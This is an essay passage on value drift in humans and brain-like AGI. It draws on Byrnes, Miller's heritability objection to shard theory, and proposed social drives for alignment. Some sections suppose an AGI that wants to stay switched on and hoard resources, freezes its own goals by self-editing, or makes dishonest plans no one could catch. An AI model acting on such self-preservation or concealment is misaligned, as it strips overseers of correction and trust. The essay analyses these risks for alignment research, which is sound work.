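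Teaching can be hard to distinguish from genetic inheritance, though. *Twin heritability models can tell you whatever you want to hear* explains that if parents pass on a trait culturally at the same rate as genes would, researchers need data on separated families, such as adopted children, to tell the two apart. The broad finding that genes matter is much more reliable than any exact heritability percentage.

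### Miller's objection to shard theory

Miller thinks evidence on heritability contradicts shard theory, in which people start with fairly crude reward circuits and learn their values from experience. He cites heritable differences in moral, religious and political values, with heritability of about 40 percent for political values. He also argues that if genes only set up a reward system before birth, heritability should fall as experience accumulates. The heritability of intelligence instead rises from about 20 percent in infancy to about 80 percent in adulthood.

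Quintin Pope replied that, at a rough guess, genes explain about half of the variation in a typical trait, including values. He said that shard theory is mainly about *how* genes influence values, and that it rules out only extreme genetic determinism.

Byrnes explained how genes could do this by acting on drives. He likes Ghirardelli chocolate, the Charles River and his neighbor Dani, and could list thousands more. Nobody has a gene for liking the Charles River, but genes may affect his sense of beauty, and he would probably like the river a bit more if he'd had his first kiss there. He guesses that describing the innate reward circuits would take thousands of lines of simplified code, while describing everything an adult likes would take millions or billions.

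His account also allows heritability to rise with age. Suppose someone's drives would make authoritarian ideas appealing, but she has a sheltered childhood and never hears any. As an adult she meets more people, reads more and eventually comes across the ideas that suit her. Two people with similar drives could then become more alike as they get older, even if they grew up apart. Alternatively, adults may answer questionnaires more reliably, which would raise measured heritability even if nothing else changed. The rise isn't universal. Miller himself cites an analysis in which the heritability of personality fell slightly with age.

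Miller's deeper objection is that people shouldn't put limits on what evolution can do just because they can't imagine how genes would do it. Shard theorists argue that the genome can't locate the concept of death in an adult brain and attach fear to it. Miller replies that the genome builds hearts and spines without locating anything in an adult body. One reader answered that the dispute is about development. Babies are born with a blink reflex but not with a desire for dollar bills, the reader argued, so that desire must develop through a lot of interaction with the world.

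Miller is right that these twin studies would be hard to explain if everyone had identical drives and learned in the same way. But learning from scratch doesn't require identical drives. If engineers ran the same learning program with many slightly different reward functions, the resulting values would be partly "heritable", even though every copy had learned all of its values.

### Heritability and the three causes

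Genes can affect values by changing any of the three causes. They can alter drives, and another reader of Miller's essay suggested that they may also alter settings of the learning architecture, such as how learning rates change with age. Genes can also affect a person's circumstances. A reader of *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL* imagined someone whose genes make him small and weak. Aggressive people are more dangerous to him, so he learns to be more fearful than a larger man with the same drives. High heritability therefore doesn't show that a value comes from the drives.

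A trait can depend heavily on genes and still have low heritability. Byrnes's *Heritability* gives the example of how many arms people have. Genes cause people to grow two arms, but most of the few exceptions come from accidents, so the heritability is low. A learning rule that was the same in everyone would have zero heritability, even if all human values depended on it. Twin studies are good at finding causes that differ between people, which excludes an architecture that everyone shares.

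Heritability also doesn't limit how much a whole population's values can change. Byrnes points out that American opinion on gay marriage changed enormously within a few decades, far too quickly for genetic change to be the cause.

The causes of change within a person may also differ from the causes of differences between people. In *Genetic and environmental influences on the stability of political attitudes*, Rasmussen, Weinschenk and colleagues (2024) followed 2,471 Danish twins for ten years. Genes and environment both helped to explain why ideology stayed stable, but only environment explained the changes. The environment that twins shared explained changes on social issues such as crime and national customs, while both shared environment and separate experiences explained changes on economic issues. The twins were in their twenties and thirties at the start, according to Dolan (2024)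 in *Twin study sheds light on what influences shifts in political ideology*, so the result may not apply to adolescents, whose drives are changing faster. It may also not apply outside Denmark. Still, it is consistent with the idea that drives influence which values adults settle on and circumstances later change those values.

Byrnes thinks that drives play a large role in adult motives and that parents have little lasting influence on personality within the normal range of middle-class homes. A child who enjoys defiant thoughts might get that reward 3,000 times a day, while praise for obedience comes a few times a day and may not feel good. His exceptions include extreme neglect, religious affiliation, party loyalty and regional accents. Parents can also make a child aware of unusual options. For example, someone who grew up in the small town of Churubusco, Indiana, is far more likely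 than other Americans to live there as an adult.

Programmers would have much more control over a brain-like AGI than parents have over a child, because they would write its reward function. The weak effects of parenting are therefore no reason to think that programmers couldn't influence the AGI's values. However, like a grown child, the AGI might drop what its teachers taught it if its reward function didn't support those lessons.

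### Differences that break the comparison

A machine would differ from people in several ways that affect how its values change, most obviously in speed. An AGI that thought 100 times as fast as a person could do a century of thinking in a year, but a test of how solar cells age would take as long as it does now. The AGI's concepts could therefore change a great deal between one real-world result and the next. Faster thinking would increase drift through reinterpretation much more than it would increase the feedback that might correct that drift.

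Values could also drift further in a machine that runs for much longer than a human lifetime. The Dutch data imply that a typical person's values move by at most about 0.6 standard deviations, relative to other people's, in 12 years. If such shifts were random and independent, they would grow with the square root of time and reach at most about 6 standard deviations after 1,200 years. A pull toward some baseline would keep the total smaller. A fixed reward function might provide that pull, but it would be toward whatever the function actually rewarded, including anything it rewarded by mistake.

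A machine wouldn't age unless someone designed it to. If people's values settle partly because their learning slows down, a machine with a constant learning rate would stay more changeable. But human societies also change because old people die and young people replace them, whereas a machine with entrenched values could keep both its values and its job indefinitely.

Copying could either reverse value drift or cause it. Engineers could undo years of drift by restoring an old copy, which nobody can do for a person. They could also run a thousand copies and keep whichever got the most work done. Traits correlated with high output would then spread, as the Price equation describes, even if no copy changed its values.

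An AGI that could modify itself would be better able to protect its goals deliberately. Byrnes notes that adults can't rewrite their own brainstems, and that most aren't trying to stop their values from drifting anyway. An AGI that could edit its own learning rule might freeze its current desires. This would reduce how much the strength of those desires drifts, but the meaning of the concepts behind them could still drift, and a mistaken edit could suddenly change the AGI's goals.

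Unequal power would weaken correction by other people, so an AGI's values could move further from theirs before anything pushed back.

Finally, the machine would have no human body or childhood. Without bodily limits such as a full stomach, one desire could dominate for much longer. Human children depend on other people for years, so many of the first concepts they come to value are about people. An AGI that began in a simulated laboratory would learn to value other things first, and by the blocking argument these could prevent later concepts from gaining value.

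### Which predictions carry over

The table applies the replacement test to six patterns found in people. "Architecture alone" means the pattern should appear in any brain-like AGI that keeps learning both facts and desires, whatever its drives.

| Human pattern | What a machine would need | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Means acquire value | Architecture alone | Value spreads from any reward to whatever regularly comes before it. |
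| Goals are reinterpreted | Architecture alone | Values belong to concepts, and concepts change as the world model grows. |
| Actions outlast rewards | Extra design choices | Stored values lag for a while in any such system, but lasting habits need something more, such as a rule that strengthens repeated actions. |
| Early experience matters | Extra design choices | At a constant learning rate, later experience overwrites early lessons that the learner keeps testing. |
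| Values settle with age | Extra design choices | This requires a falling learning rate or an unchanging environment. |
| Concern for others persists | Human-like drives | Without social drives, other people matter only as a means to something else. |

Early experience is the hardest to classify. A learner can keep avoiding whatever it disliked at first without being designed to, but how strongly it does so depends on engineers' choices, such as how curious to make the AGI and how often to change its tasks.

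The table partly supports the idea that human value drift predicts how an AGI's values will change, but not what it will come to value. We can't predict what an AGI will long for from a banker's longing for the sea, but the process that led the banker to value going to sea for its own sake would also work in an AGI, which could come to value solar cells in the same way.

Much of the form of value change depends on engineering, including how fast values change, whether they settle and how long habits last, so it may differ between people and machines. Human openness to change may also depend on the drive for approval. Some of the content does carry over, because certain things are useful for almost any goal. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes says that any goal-seeking agent will want to avoid confusion, since confused agents achieve less. For the same reason,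 it will probably want to have money and equipment and to stay switched on, and these could then become ends in themselves, as money does for a miser. So people and machines are most likely to share a desire for resources and knowledge, while kindness is among the values they are least likely to share.

### The case for optimism

People keep learning and their desires keep changing throughout their lives, yet many stay decent for 80 years, so a brain-like architecture doesn't inevitably produce ruthlessness. Byrnes reasons that if people can bring about a good future, sufficiently human-like AGIs probably can too, and if people can't, we are in trouble whatever we build.

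The copy would have to include the human drives. Byrnes cites high-functioning sociopaths, who understand ethics well enough to answer questions about it but aren't motivated by it. They presumably have much the same learning architecture as everyone else but quite different social drives. They may differ in other ways too, but they are about the closest natural equivalent to the replacement test in humans.

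Byrnes traces much of human social life to four related drives. Sympathy Reward makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that they are suffering. Approval Reward works the same way when the friend is thinking about *you*, so people want others to like them and can feel proud of themselves. The signs are reversed for enemies, so Schadenfreude Reward makes an enemy's suffering pleasant and Provocation Reward makes people want to pick fights. Programmers could leave out these last two drives, as well as teenage angst.

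Sympathy Reward wouldn't be safe by itself. Byrnes thinks a powerful AGI that wanted only to maximize people's pleasure might strap everyone to tables and give them heroin. Approval Reward is supposed to prevent this by making the AGI take pride in respecting people's wishes. He argues that a workable balance should exist, since a very weak Sympathy Reward would do nothing and an extremely strong one would overwhelm everything else. This argument makes a balance plausible but doesn't show how wide the safe range is or where it lies.

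The AGI would also have to sympathize with the right things. It might care about people as little as people care about bacteria if its sympathy is too narrow, or spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears if its sympathy is too broad.

It is also unclear whether an agent would stay decent if it were far more powerful than the people around it. When Byrnes is tempted to say something dishonest, he imagines someone catching him and feels ashamed. A superintelligence could make plans that nobody would ever catch, so this fear might not restrain it. But Byrnes also worries about being caught in lies that the other person wouldn't mind, and openly annoying people hardly bothers him if he is sure he is right. He concludes that he cares mostly about living up to his image of himself. People can even be guided by how they imagine a cartoon character would judge them, and power over real people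 doesn't change that judgment.

This is one man's introspection, and he calls himself more neurotic than most. He thinks that motives of this kind can withstand extreme inequality of power, but only in certain setups. His favorite candidate starts with a drive that makes confusion unpleasant and understanding delightful. Through Approval Reward, a learner with this drive could learn to take pride in being honest and clear with others. He admits that nobody would think of such a roundabout method without the human example.

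Parents can't control whom their teenagers come to admire, but programmers could choose whose approval the AGI found rewarding. Even so, an approximate copy of human drives might not be enough to make the AGI humanlike. Byrnes thinks that genes affect adult personality in a strongly non-additive way, meaning that the effect of one gene depends on many others. This would explain why people resemble their identical twins so much more than their other relatives. If small differences in drives can have such large effects, a machine with almost human drives could still turn out very unlike any person.
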